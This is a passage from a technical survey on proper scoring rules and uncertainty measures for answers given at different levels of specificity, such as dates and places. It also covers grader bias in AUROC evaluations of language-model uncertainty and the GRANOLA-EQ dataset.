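For example, a forecast might give 1998 a probability of 0.9, October a probability of 0.8 if the year is 1998, and the first of the month a probability of 0.5 if the month is October. If the launch was on 1 October 1998, the penalties are 0.15, 0.32 and 1.00 bits, so most of the total comes from the day. The total is 1.47 bits, the same as the penalty for giving the exact date a probability of 0.36. Averaging this equality over the forecaster's own probabilities gives the chain rule for entropy, so the profile by level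 is the uncertainty measure that matches this score.

Predicting a continent and then a country within it should earn the same total score as predicting the country directly. Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, call this property aggregation coherence. The Brier score lacks it. In their example, three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the last two form a group. If the outcome with probability 0.3 occurs, the direct Brier penalty is 0.78, but scoring the group and then the outcome within it gives $0.50 + 0.32$, or 0.82. The logarithmic penalty is 1.74 bits either way.

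They prove that the logarithmic score, up to scaling and constants, is the only score that is strictly proper, has aggregation coherence, and depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome. They also cite an older theorem that reaches the same conclusion without requiring aggregation coherence. The case for the logarithmic score therefore rests mainly on whether the probabilities of the other outcomes should matter. They should matter to someone who wants near misses penalized less than wild errors.

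### When the reference gives only the year

Reference answers are often less specific than the forecast. If the reference is "1998", the natural penalty is $-\log_2 P(1998)$, where $P(1998)$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the days in that year. The forecast above gets 0.15 bits, the first of its three terms. Two forecasts that agree about the year get the same penalty even if they disagree about the day, so this score is proper but not strictly proper for the exact date.

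Researchers who train classifiers on partial labels interpret those labels in the same way. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Active Learning* (2022) treats the label "feline" as the set containing "lion", "panther" and the other felines. For systems that predict a single label rather than probabilities, *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss* (2020) uses the smallest penalty the prediction would receive against any member of the set. "1 October 1998" then receives no penalty when the reference is "1998", which matches Lamb and colleagues' grading rule for dates.

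Scoring needs more care when some references give the day and others give only the year. Suppose the true month is equally likely to be March or October 1998, and the reference gives the month if it is October but only "1998" if it is March. An honest forecaster's penalty is one bit for October and zero for "1998", an average of 0.5 bits. A forecaster who claims to be certain of October always has a penalty of zero. The score is no longer proper, because the vagueness of the reference depends on the true month. Heitjan and Rubin's condition for coarse data rules out this kind of dependence, and here it applies to the references instead of the samples.

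A scorer who knows how the references become vague can correct the penalty. In this example "1998" always means March, so the penalty for that reference should be $-\log_2 P(\text{March})$. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) shows that the theory of proper scores extends to such cases, as long as the probabilities of the observed labels depend linearly on those of the true outcomes. In practice nobody knows why a question set gives a year for one event and a full date for another. Scoring every question at the coarsest level its references share avoids the problem but ignores the finer detail.

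#### Credit for near misses

Adding up probabilities can also go wrong when the sets overlap. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* describes how FluSight, an influenza forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gave credit for forecasts that were nearly right. If the season peaked in week 10, the score was the logarithm of the combined probability of weeks 9, 10 and 11.

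Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that this rule is improper. For example, a forecaster who thinks weeks 9, 10 and 11 are equally likely expects a penalty of 0.39 bits for reporting that, but zero for putting all the probability on week 10, because week 10 counts as close enough to all three. According to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, the contest has scored only the correct bin since the 2019/20 season.

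Years do not have this problem because they do not overlap. Every day belongs to exactly one year, whereas week 10 falls within the tolerance ranges of weeks 9, 10 and 11. A grader can therefore score probabilities properly at the level of the year by accepting any date in the right year, but not by accepting any date within a week of the reference.

### Ordered outcomes and numerical ranges

The ranked probability score gives credit for closeness and is still strictly proper. It applies to outcomes with a natural order, such as years or days. If $F(k)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at or before $k$, and $i$ is the true outcome,

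$$\mathrm{RPS} = \sum_k \left(F(k) - \mathbf{1}[i \le k]\right)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i \le k]$ is 1 if the true outcome is at or before $k$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true year is 1998. A forecast split evenly between 1998 and 1999 gets 0.25, because its cumulative probability is wrong by a half at one year. A forecast split evenly between 1998 and 2007 gets 2.25, because it is wrong by a half at nine years. The Brier and logarithmic scores do not distinguish the two forecasts.

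Grouping by year treats the difference between 31 December 1998 and 1 January 1999 as equal to that between any two dates in different years. The ranked probability score also solves this problem when it is counted in days. Its entropy is 0.25 days for an even split between those two dates and 91.25 days for an even split between two dates a year apart.

For forecasts in the form of ranges, Bracher and colleagues describe the interval score. A forecaster gives a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the truth $y$ with probability $1 - \alpha$, with equal chances of missing on either side. The penalty is

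$$(u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(\text{distance by which } y \text{ falls outside the range}).$$

The penalty therefore grows with the width of the range and, if the range misses, with the size of the miss. In the launch-year example from the discussion of what people prefer, the correct year is 1998. As an 80% range ($\alpha = 0.2$), "1995 to 1997" misses by one year and has a penalty of $2 + 10 \times 1 = 12$. "1950 to 2010" contains the correct year but has a penalty of 60 because it is so wide. A proper score can therefore rank a narrow miss above a wide hit, as some people did in Yaniv and Foster's studies. If both are given as 98% ranges, however, the order reverses, because the narrow range's penalty rises to 102 while the wide one's stays at 60.

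A model that answers "1998" gives a range, from 1 January to 31 December, but no confidence level, so the interval score's penalty for a miss is undefined. The score also measures width in days, so narrowing an answer from the year to the month reduces the width penalty far more than narrowing it from the month to the day. It therefore rewards specificity more like the share-excluded measure of content than like bits.

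Whether a score should reward closeness depends on the forecast's purpose. In an example by Bracher and colleagues, two forecasts of a case count have averages of 60 and 80, and the actual count is 190. The logarithmic score is slightly better for the lower forecast (9.37 against 9.69 in natural logarithms), because that forecast is more spread out and gives 190 a little more probability. A score that combines intervals at several levels is better for the higher forecast (87.8 against 103.9). Bracher and colleagues argue that the higher forecast would have been more useful to a hospital planning its beds.

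### Hierarchical error distance is improper

Birthplaces, professions and animal species have levels but, unlike dates, no order. Image classification researchers have long measured errors on such hierarchies by hierarchical error distance. They take the most probable class, find the lowest category that contains both it and the true class, and count the levels from that category down to the deepest class within it. Mistaking one breed of dog for another therefore counts as a smaller error than mistaking a dog for an elephant.

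Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi prove in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) that this measure is improper. Their counterexample has three classes, of which $a$ and $b$ share a category and $c$ is in a separate one. The penalty is 1 for confusing $a$ with $b$ and 2 for confusing either with $c$. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.333 for $a$, 0.300 for $b$ and 0.367 for $c$.

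- An honest forecast ranks $c$ first and has an expected cost of $0.633 \times 2$, or 1.27.
- A forecast that swaps the probabilities of $b$ and $c$ ranks $b$ first and has an expected cost of $0.333 \times 1 + 0.367 \times 2$, or 1.07.

The false forecast does better because $b$ is close to another likely class. Replacing the top class's distance with a probability-weighted average distance over the whole forecast does not fix this. The average is linear in the forecast probabilities, so the forecaster does best by putting all the probability on the class with the lowest expected distance.

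Tree distance can still be a good loss for choosing one answer. If confusing categories really is twice as bad, $b$ is a better guess than $c$. The error is using the same distance to decide whose probabilities are better.

### Hierarchical cross-entropy and balanced weights

One way to build a proper score for a hierarchy is to weight the levels of the logarithmic score differently. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) introduced hierarchical cross-entropy to train image classifiers. It multiplies each term of the sum by $e^{-\alpha h}$, where $h$ is the depth of the level. For dates, the year has depth 1, the month 2 and the day 3. At $\alpha = 0$, all weights are 1 and the score is the ordinary logarithmic score. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22. The penalty of 1.47 bits in the earlier example drops to 0.43, and the year's share of it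 rises from 10% to 21%.

Urbani, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Superclasses for Learning from Hierarchical Databases*, studied a more general family. For every category $v$ on the path from the top of the tree down to the true class, the forecaster pays for the total probability $P_v$ placed in that category:

$$S = -\sum_{v \text{ on the path}} w_v \log_2 P_v.$$

Setting every weight $w_v$ to 1 is simplest, but it makes the score improper if some paths are longer than others. Suppose a hierarchy divides 1998 into two halves but leaves 1999 whole, and a forecaster believes each of the three has a probability of one third. The forecaster then minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 0.4 for each half of 1998 and 0.2 for 1999, because a launch in 1998 is scored twice, once for the year and once for the half.

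Urbani and colleagues prove that the score is proper exactly when the weights are balanced, meaning that they add up to the same total on every path. Adding a little probability to a class in an honest forecast lowers the expected penalty at a rate equal to the total weight on that class's path. If one path has a larger total than another, a forecaster can therefore lower the expected penalty by moving probability to the heavier path. In the example, giving 1999 a weight of 2 makes the honest forecast the best one again. Year, month and day always form paths of equal length, but places often don't, because a database may list regions for one country and none for another. Hierarchical cross-entropy is balanced on any tree, and Hilfiker and colleagues show that all balanced scores with positive weights are strictly proper.

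Urbani and colleagues used a balanced score to train two image networks on three datasets. When there were few training images, the score brought the predicted classes closer to the true ones without lowering accuracy. It made little difference with the full datasets. Their evaluation included the expected tree distance, which is improper, so results on that measure show that the predictions were closer but don't show whether the probabilities were better.

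These scores work only if all the probability is on the most specific classes. The path to "1998" is the start of the path to every day in 1998, so if the weights are positive, its total is always smaller than the total for any of those days. Weights that balance for the days therefore cannot also balance for the year.

### The Resistance score

Hilfiker and colleagues propose a score without this restriction. They call it the Resistance score because on a general network it uses the electrical resistance between two points when every link is a one-ohm resistor. On a tree, this equals the number of steps between them. If $d(j,k)$ is the number of steps between answers $j$ and $k$, the penalty when $i$ is true is

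$$S_{\mathrm{res}} = \sum_j p_j\, d(i,j) - \frac{1}{2} \sum_j \sum_k p_j\, p_k\, d(j,k).$$

The first term, the expected distance from the truth, is improper by itself. The second subtracts half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast, so a forecaster no longer gains by concentrating all the probability on one central answer. Hilfiker and colleagues prove that the combination is strictly proper. They also show that it equals the ranked probability score when the outcomes form a line and is equivalent to the Brier score when every outcome is linked to every other.

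On a tree the formula simplifies. The number of steps between two answers is the number of categories that contain one of them but not the other, counting each answer as a category that contains itself. It follows that

$$S_{\mathrm{res}} = \sum_v \left(P_v - \mathbf{1}[i \text{ is in } v]\right)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all categories below the top and $P_v$ is the total probability in category $v$. The Resistance score thus adds up squared errors for every year, month and day, as the Urbani family adds up logarithms. It never becomes infinite, which is useful with only ten samples, because an answer that no sample gives has an estimated probability of zero.

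#### Ten classifiers on ImageNet

Hilfiker and colleagues tested the scores on ten image classifiers, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They arranged the classes in a tree of 1,816 nodes taken from WordNet and set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for hierarchical cross-entropy. The table shows five of the ten classifiers. "Top-five distance" is the average hierarchical error distance of the five most probable classes.

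| Classifier | Wrong top class | Top-five distance | Logarithmic score (natural log) | Hierarchical cross-entropy | Resistance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 17.9% | 6.47 | 0.782 | 0.048 | 1.011 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.6% | 7.16 | 0.938 | 0.050 | 1.084 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 20.7% | 6.19 | 0.904 | 0.055 | 1.177 |
| ViT-S/16 | 21.2% | 5.97 | 0.834 | 0.044 | 1.103 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 32.3% | 6.46 | 1.344 | 0.069 | 1.734 |

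Top-five distance is unreliable here. Its rank correlation with the error rate across the ten classifiers is −0.07, and it ranks ResNet-50 last although only two classifiers make fewer errors. The Resistance score has a rank correlation of 0.99 with the error rate and 0.94 with the logarithmic score. This agreement is reassuring, but it also means that using the Resistance score instead of a simple error count hardly changes how the classifiers rank.

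The scores differ more on single images. For a picture of a tabby cat, ResNet-50 gave "tabby" a probability of 0.585, while Swin-Tiny gave it 0.308 and gave "tiger cat" a higher probability. ResNet-50 does better on the logarithmic score. But Swin-Tiny put 83% of its probability on cats, compared with 70% for ResNet-50, and it does better on both hierarchical scores.

The two hierarchical scores rank two models differently on a picture of a hot dog. ViT-S/16 gave "bagel" a probability of 0.761 and "hotdog" 0.008, while Swin-Tiny gave "hotdog" 0.173 and spread the rest widely. Hierarchical cross-entropy ranks ViT-S/16 higher because a bagel is in nearly the right category, while the Resistance score ranks Swin-Tiny higher. Both rankings are defensible, because the right choice depends on how much credit a forecast should get for the right broad category when it misses the exact answer.

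All ten classifiers assigned probability only to the 1,000 most specific classes. None could give a broader answer such as "cat" or "some kind of food", so the experiment does not test how the Resistance score treats vague answers.

### What probability on "1998" means

Hilfiker and colleagues list the Resistance score as suitable for forecasts that put probability on broad categories as well as specific ones. For dates, though, probability on "1998" can mean either that the outcome is the category itself, for instance because the reference will give only the year, or that the launch was on some day in 1998 that the forecaster cannot name.

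Tree distance is suitable only when "1998" is itself an outcome. It places "1998" two steps from "1 October 1998", as if only one could be true, although a launch on that day is also a launch in 1998. A model's answer of "1998" nearly always means that the launch was on some day in that year.

The entropy of the Resistance score shows what follows for an uncertainty measure. It is the second term of the score without the minus sign:

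$$H_{\mathrm{res}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_j \sum_k p_j\, p_k\, d(j,k) = \sum_v P_v\,(1 - P_v).$$

In the date example, 1998 contains 0.9 of the samples, 1999 contains 0.1, October 1998 contains 0.5 and 1 October contains 0.4. The entropy is $0.09 + 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.24$, or 0.67. Of this, 0.27 comes from pairs that include "1999" and 0.40 from nested pairs, which do not conflict. The two-dates example has an entropy of 0.96, of which 0.32 comes from nested pairs. The measure therefore ranks the two examples correctly, but it gets several simpler comparisons wrong.

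| Even split between | Relation | Steps | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "October 1998" and "1 October 1998" | nested | 1 | 0.25 |
| "1998" and "1 October 1998" | nested | 2 | 0.50 |
| "1998" and "1999" | conflicting | 2 | 0.50 |
| "1 October 1998" and "2 October 1998" | conflicting | 2 | 0.50 |
| "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998" | conflicting | 4 | 1.00 |

A model that gives the exact date half the time and only the year the other half counts as just as uncertain as one that gives two different years equally often.

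The penalty also depends on how the reference is written. In the date example, it is 0.63 if the reference is "1 October 1998" and 0.43 if it is "1998", although the samples and the launch date are the same. If the five vaguer samples within 1998 had also named 1 October, the penalty against the full date would be only 0.04. Most of the 0.63 therefore comes from treating "1998" and "October 1998" as wrong answers.

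Suppose a forecaster knows only that the year is 1998, and the references always give a full date. Putting all the probability on "1998" leads to a penalty of 2, while spreading it evenly over the 365 days has an expected penalty of about 1.91. The even spread has the lowest expected penalty because it matches what the forecaster believes and the score is strictly proper. Putting probability on "1998" itself makes sense only if "1998" can be the outcome. Outcomes like this do occur in other problems, such as tracing an epidemic, which Hilfiker and colleagues also study. There, every node in the network is a person who may have been the source.

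### Why nested distances cannot be zero

If nested answers do not conflict, the obvious repair is to set the distance between them to zero and keep a positive distance between conflicting ones. The result is no longer a proper score. Scores with the form of the Resistance score, known as kernel scores, are proper only if

$$\sum_j \sum_k x_j\, x_k\, d(j,k) \le 0$$

for all weights $x$ that add up to zero. Take two conflicting answers, "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998", at a distance of 1, and the vague answer "1998" at a distance of 0 from both. With weights of $(1, 1, -2)$, only the conflicting pair contributes, and the sum is +2.

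A forecaster can therefore gain by inventing a conflict. Someone who is certain that the outcome will be "1998", and reports that, has a penalty of zero. Reporting an even split between 1 October and 5 March instead would lower the penalty to −0.25, because both dates are at distance zero from "1998" and the second term lowers the penalty when a forecast is spread out.

The same weights show how small the nested distance can be. If the vague answer is at distance $s$ from each date and the dates are at distance $c$ from each other, the sum is $2c - 8s$, so $s$ must be at least a quarter of $c$. If the vague answer covers $m$ dates that all conflict equally, the bound becomes

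$$s \ge \frac{m-1}{2m}\,c,$$

which approaches one half as $m$ grows. On the tree, "1998" is exactly half as far from 1 October as 1 October is from 5 March. The tree distances are thus close to the smallest that a proper kernel score allows for a year full of conflicting days, and making the lower links of the tree shorter would shrink both distances together. Similarity kernels ran into a related limit with the same three answers.

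Every other strictly proper score also counts a difference in specificity as uncertainty when the sampled answers themselves are the outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the entropy of a strictly proper score is strictly concave, which means that a mixture of two different forecasts has higher entropy than the two forecasts have on average. If a forecast certain of "1998" and a forecast certain of "1 October 1998" both have zero entropy, any mixture of them has more than zero.

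Yager's measure of conflict, which does ignore such differences, is not the entropy of any proper score. For a proper score, a mixture can never have less entropy than the average of its parts. An even split between the two dates has a conflict of 1 bit and "1998" alone has none, but mixing them half and half gives 0.21 bits, which is below the average of 0.5. This is another case of vague samples diluting conflict. Conflict can still be a useful warning sign, but it is not the penalty that an honest forecaster should expect under any proper score.

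#### Scoring the day instead of the answer

The difficulty disappears if the outcomes are the possible launch days and each sampled answer is a statement about them. Nine of the ten samples in the date example put the launch in 1998, so if that year is correct, the logarithmic penalty at the level of the year is 0.15 bits, however much detail the samples contain. This score can ignore the detail because it is proper but not strictly proper for the full date.

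Scoring the exact date requires an assumption about what the vague samples imply, and the penalty depends on that assumption. The profile by level assumes that vague samples are distributed like the specific ones, which gives 1 October 1998 a probability of 0.9. Splitting the vague samples equally over days gives it 0.404.

| True date | Penalty if vague samples follow the specific ones | Penalty if vague samples are split equally |
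|---|---|---|
| 1 October 1998 | 0.15 bits | 1.31 bits |
| 5 March 1998 | infinite | 9.83 bits |

The profile scores much better when the specific samples are right, but extremely badly when they are wrong. A developer who uses it for scoring should therefore reserve a little probability for dates that no sample names. Given enough questions with known exact dates, the developer can then compare average penalties to see which assumption fits a given model better, because a proper score gives a lower average penalty to probabilities closer to the truth. A developer who draws new samples and asks for the full date needs neither assumption, since each sample names a day.

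## Testing whether a measure handles specificity correctly

Researchers usually judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, which requires marking every answer right or wrong. A grader, now often another language model, does this by comparing each answer with a reference. If the grader rejects true answers that are vaguer than the reference, a measure that counts vagueness as uncertainty scores higher for assigning those answers high uncertainty.

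Suppose a model answers 100 invented questions about dates, and every reference is a full date. On 50 questions, all ten samples give the true date. On 20, half the samples give the true date and half give only the true year, and the answer that goes to the grader is the year. On the other 30, the samples are evenly split between two years and the graded answer is false. Semantic entropy is zero for the 50 unanimous questions and one bit for the rest. Yager's measure of conflict is one bit for the 30 questions with false answers and zero for the rest. The AUROC of each measure, with ties counted as half, depends on the grader:

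| Grader's verdict on a true year | Semantic entropy | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The samples and the scores are the same in both rows, but the order of the two measures reverses.

Rejecting the year "1998" can be reasonable, since it is no use to someone who needs the day. But the label "wrong" then covers both a true year and a false date, and a user should ask for more detail after a true year but distrust a false date.

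### Random and systematic grading errors

Grading errors do limited harm if they have nothing to do with the measure under test. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive the effect. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that are right, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong. Their formula simplifies to

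$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

If both shares are 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Every measure's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so with enough questions the ranking of the measures stays the same. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025) gives a similar result for labels that flip at random, and the two formulas agree when half the answers are correct.

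The ranking of measures can change when the grader's errors and the measure's scores depend on the same feature of the answer. Santilli and colleagues showed this for length by comparing eight measures under seven graders, including baselines that only count the tokens or characters in an answer. These baselines were competitive under graders based on word overlap or embeddings, but came last under language-model judges. The proof covers any shared feature, and specificity is a likely one that would be harder to notice than length.

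Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges, which agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers. The prompt for their main judge, which they took from Farquhar and colleagues, centers on the question "does the proposed answer mean the same as the expected answer?" A judge that takes this question literally should answer no for "1998" and "1 October 1998", whichever is the reference. A judge without length bias can therefore still reject true answers because they are more or less specific than the reference.

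There is some evidence that judges do this. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on legal questions, a language-model grader and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The grader rejected 10.8% of all the answers that humans had marked correct, and accepted only 0.9% that humans had marked incorrect. The paper's example of a wrongful rejection is consistent with the facts but underspecified. Less directly, Ellinger and colleagues found that the gap in Granuscore between a model's answer and the reference alone separated correct from unsuccessful responses with an AUROC of 0.62. Strict grading could cause this, but their references were also more specific on the questions that models got wrong, so difficulty may explain it.

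Using several judges is only a partial remedy. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose averaging the AUROC computed under each of several judges, and find that four judges roughly halve the random variation. Averaging also makes it harder to favour a method through the choice of grader. In their experiments, choosing the most favourable grader raised the share of cases in which perplexity, a simple measure based on token probabilities, ranked among the top three from 12.5% to 44%. But *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share. If they all take "mean the same" literally, the resulting error remains in the average. Ielanskyi and colleagues also suggest tasks that a program can check exactly, such as mathematics and code, but these seldom have correct answers at several levels of detail.

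Changing the judge's instructions takes less work. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) uses a rubric that lists "Correct Vagueness" among the grounds for accepting an answer, and its judge was about 92% accurate on short answers. This avoids wrongly rejecting answers that are correct but vague, but the judge then gives "in the twentieth century" the same mark as the exact date.

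### The prompt behind Evidential Semantic Entropy

In the experiments where EVSE beat semantic entropy by 1.8 points, Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues graded answers by asking GPT-4o-mini the same question about meaning. They also told the models to answer "as briefly as possible", which encourages answers such as "1998".

Strict grading could favour EVSE over semantic entropy. If one set of samples has nine of "1 October 1998" and one of "1998", and a second set has the reverse, semantic entropy is the same for both, but EVSE is 0.29 bits for the first and 0.99 bits for the second. The graded answer is an extra sample drawn at low temperature, so it will usually be the full date for the first set and the year for the second. If the reference is the full date, a literal grader will accept the date and reject the year, even though both are true. EVSE will then appear to have predicted an error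 that semantic entropy missed.

If the reference gives only the year, as it did in the BSkyB case, the bias goes the other way. A literal grader then rejects "1 October 1998", the answer to which EVSE assigned the lower uncertainty. The net effect depends on how specific the references are and how literally GPT-4o-mini interprets the question. To estimate the second factor, one could give GPT-4o-mini a hundred pairs of true answers that differ in specificity, in both orders, and count the rejections.

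Grading is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because EVSE gained just as much on the arithmetic problems. But it could explain some of the gain on the other three sets of questions, and no ablation that keeps the same grader can show how much.

### GRANOLA-EQ

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) replaced the single reference answer with a list of true answers that runs from specific to vague. They started from EntityQuestions, a set of questions generated from Wikidata facts, and added the vaguer answers automatically.

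1. They kept 16 kinds of question, such as where someone was born or who wrote a book. They dropped kinds whose answers were already coarse, such as which continent a place is on.
2. They looked up short Wikidata descriptions of the entities in the question and the answer, such as "Bengali poet and dramatist".
3. They gave all this to PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, with instructions to list answers from finest to coarsest and to stop before trivial ones such as "a person".
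4. They removed questions with a description that did not fit, which usually meant that the lookup had found the wrong entity. For the author of *Enduring Love*, for example, it had found the film instead of the novel. They also deleted a fixed list of trivial answers.

The result, GRANOLA-EQ, has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. For example, the answers to where Fiona Lewis was born are "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England". Yona and colleagues checked 124 questions by hand and found that every generated answer was true. About 6% of the examples had an uninformative answer, such as "a music label" for a question about someone's music label, and 9% had levels in the wrong order. None of the 16 kinds of question is about a date, although the paper opens with Barack Obama's date of birth.

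Two scores replace the single verdict. If $i$ is the finest level at which a model's answer matches the list, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it matches at any level}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \text{informativeness} = e^{-\lambda(i-1)},$$

and informativeness is zero if nothing matches. The number $\lambda$ sets how quickly the credit falls. At $\lambda = 0.5$, "Westcliff-on-Sea" earns 1, "Essex" 0.61 and "England" 0.37. "I don't know" earns no informativeness and does not count towards accuracy.

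Informativeness depends on an answer's position in the question's list of answers, not on how much it rules out. "An economist" is the second of two answers to one question and scores 0.61, while "a playwright" is the third of three answers to another and scores 0.37, though neither is clearly more informative. PaLM 2-L also chose the levels separately for each question, so the same answer can have different positions. Ellinger and colleagues rescaled the levels to run from 1 to 4 and found that "England", which occurs 487 times, had an average level of 3.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. Informativeness can therefore rank two answers to the same question, but averages over different questions are hard to interpret.

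#### Later work

Ellinger and colleagues trained Granuscore on GRANOLA-EQ, and Ellinger and Groh used it to train and test models that adjust their level of detail. Neither paper used it to compare uncertainty measures.

For dates and places, Ellinger and Groh also replaced the position weights with content in bits, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If an answer narrows $N$ equally likely possibilities to $n$, and the finest answer would narrow them to $n^*$, its credit is

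$$G = \frac{\log(N/n)}{\log(N/n^*)}.$$

The scale starts from a range of 1,000 years. A correct decade scores 0.36, a correct year 0.54 and a correct day 1. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level, and giving no answer scores 0. The starting range is arbitrary, but reducing it tenfold to 100 years would lower the credit for a year only to 0.44. For dates, this scale is better than one based on an answer's position in the list of levels, because the credit for a year doesn't depend on how many levels are listed.

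### How much single-level grading missed

With its default way of answering, PaLM 2-L matched the finest reference on 49.5% of the questions in GRANOLA-EQ. Another 5.6% of its answers matched only a coarser reference, and 44.9% matched none. Grading against only the finest reference therefore understated accuracy by about six points, and one in nine of the answers marked wrong was correct. The gap was similar for other methods that did not combine samples, but rose to nearly 20 points for methods that steer the model towards a level of specificity it can support, such as Yona and colleagues' own DRAG.

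The understatement was largest for obscure subjects. When Yona and colleagues sorted the questions by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page, DRAG's accuracy against the finest reference fell steeply for less-viewed subjects, while its multi-level accuracy, which accepts a match at any level, stayed nearly flat. Guessing may explain some of this stability, because coarse answers are easier to guess. If asked where a person with a Russian-sounding name was born, a model that has never come across that person can answer "Russia" and will often be right. Multi-level accuracy is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of what a model knows.

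Grading by textual similarity doesn't solve the problem. Yona and colleagues used BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two texts are in meaning, to compare PaLM 2-L's answers with the most specific reference answer. Answers that matched this reference scored 0.83 on average, answers that were correct but less specific scored 0.28, and wrong answers scored 0.26. No threshold on such a score could separate the last two groups well.

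Even the small gap for ordinary answers can affect a comparison of uncertainty measures. Suppose two measures both have an AUROC of 0.80 at separating PaLM 2-L's false answers from those that match the finest reference. The first rates true but coarse answers like the false ones, and the second rates them like the precise ones. The first scores 0.80 and the second 0.77 under single-level grading, but these scores swap if the grader accepts true answers at any level. The choice of grader can therefore reverse the ranking, and many published gains are smaller than this three-point difference.

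### Five direct tests

We can detect some faults in a measure without a grader, because we can tell from how the answers are related how the measure should behave. Five tests cover the faults in the earlier examples.

- **Vague restatement.** Replace one of ten samples of "1 October 1998" with "1998". A true but vaguer restatement should create no conflict.
- **Hidden contradiction.** Start with an even split between 1 October and 5 March 1998, then replace eight of the ten samples with "1998", leaving one of each date. The score should still show clearly that the dates disagree, in every order of the samples.
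- **Finer frame.** Count the possibilities in days instead of years without changing any answer. The amount of conflict should stay the same.
- **Trivial answers.** Compare ten samples of "at some time" with ten of "1 October 1998". The result should not credit the empty answers with the same content.
- **Level asked for.** Use the two-dates example, first for a question about the year and then for one about the day. The uncertainty should be zero for the year and positive for the day.

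The trivial-answer test is worth running because some evaluation rules fail it. Ellinger and Groh compared answers in pairs, preferring a correct answer to a refusal, a refusal to a wrong answer, and the more specific of two correct answers. Under this rule, generic answers such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model tested, because a correct answer beats a wrong one even when it is uninformative.

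The table shows how the main measures, in their usual form, perform on the tests, assuming perfect entailment judgements. The numbers are the scores in the test. The finer-frame test changes nothing for measures that don't use a list of possibilities.

| Measure | Vague restatement | Hidden contradiction | Finer frame | Trivial answers | Level asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | fails (0.47 bits) | passes (0.92 bits) | no frame | fails | fails |
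| Non-defeating grouping | passes (0 bits) | fails (0 bits in most orders) | no frame | fails | fails |
| Profile by level | passes (0 bits) | passes (1 bit for the month) | passes | passes | passes |
| Conflict and nonspecificity, reported together | passes (conflict 0) | fails (conflict 0.03 bits) | passes (0.47 bits for the date example) | passes | in part |
| EVSE | fails (0.29 bits) | passes (1.57 bits) | fails (1.62 or 6.33 bits for the date example) | fails | fails |
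| Kernel Language Entropy | fails (0.30 bits, against 0.22 for full agreement) | fails (0.46 bits) | no frame | fails | fails |
| Directed graph | fails (1.90, against 1.00 for full agreement) | fails (1.22) | no frame | fails | fails |
| Logical graph | passes (0 bits) | passes (2 bits) | no frame | fails | fails |

Conflict and nonspecificity only partly pass the level test. The unit of nonspecificity can match the question, but the conflict in the two-dates example stays at 0.59 bits even if the user wants only the year. Where a hierarchy exists, all the measures would do better on this test if a program first reduced every answer to the level the user needs.

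Semantic entropy and EVSE pass the hidden-contradiction test because they count every difference between groups as uncertainty, including the difference between the year and either date. The vague samples therefore raise the score when they should not affect it, which is why both measures fail on the vague restatement.

The profile by level is the only measure that passes all five tests, but this is weak evidence in its favour, because the tests are based on the same idea of good behaviour as the profile, and nobody seems to have tried the profile on a large set of real questions. The logical graph does nearly as well without a hierarchy. Its main weakness is that a detail invented in one sample counts as much as a detail that ten samples agree on, and none of the five tests checks for this.

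A measure can fail some of these tests and still be useful. Semantic entropy fails three of them, yet in 2024 it predicted errors better than the measures it was compared with, presumably because real samples conflict often enough that the faults matter little on average. The tests are most useful to developers whose questions often have correct answers at several levels of specificity. They should test the complete system, including the entailment model, because an entailment model that confuses nested answers with conflicting ones could make any measure in the table fail. A few hundred sets of answers built from real dates and places should be used for this.

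### An experiment on current models

The direct tests don't measure how well an uncertainty measure predicts errors. Existing AUROC results do, but they don't distinguish between gains from handling vagueness, from the leftover probability of unsampled answers, and from the grader. One experiment could separate these three sources.

1. Collect three sets of questions. Ellinger and Groh's data supply 1,639 birth dates and 1,539 death dates. GRANOLA-EQ supplies places and people. Arithmetic problems serve as a control because their answers have no levels.
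2. Draw ten samples per question at temperature 1, plus one low-temperature answer for grading, from several current models. EVSE needs token probabilities, so most of the models should be open-weight ones, such as Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B, which Ellinger and Groh used. Measures that need only text can also run on closed models.
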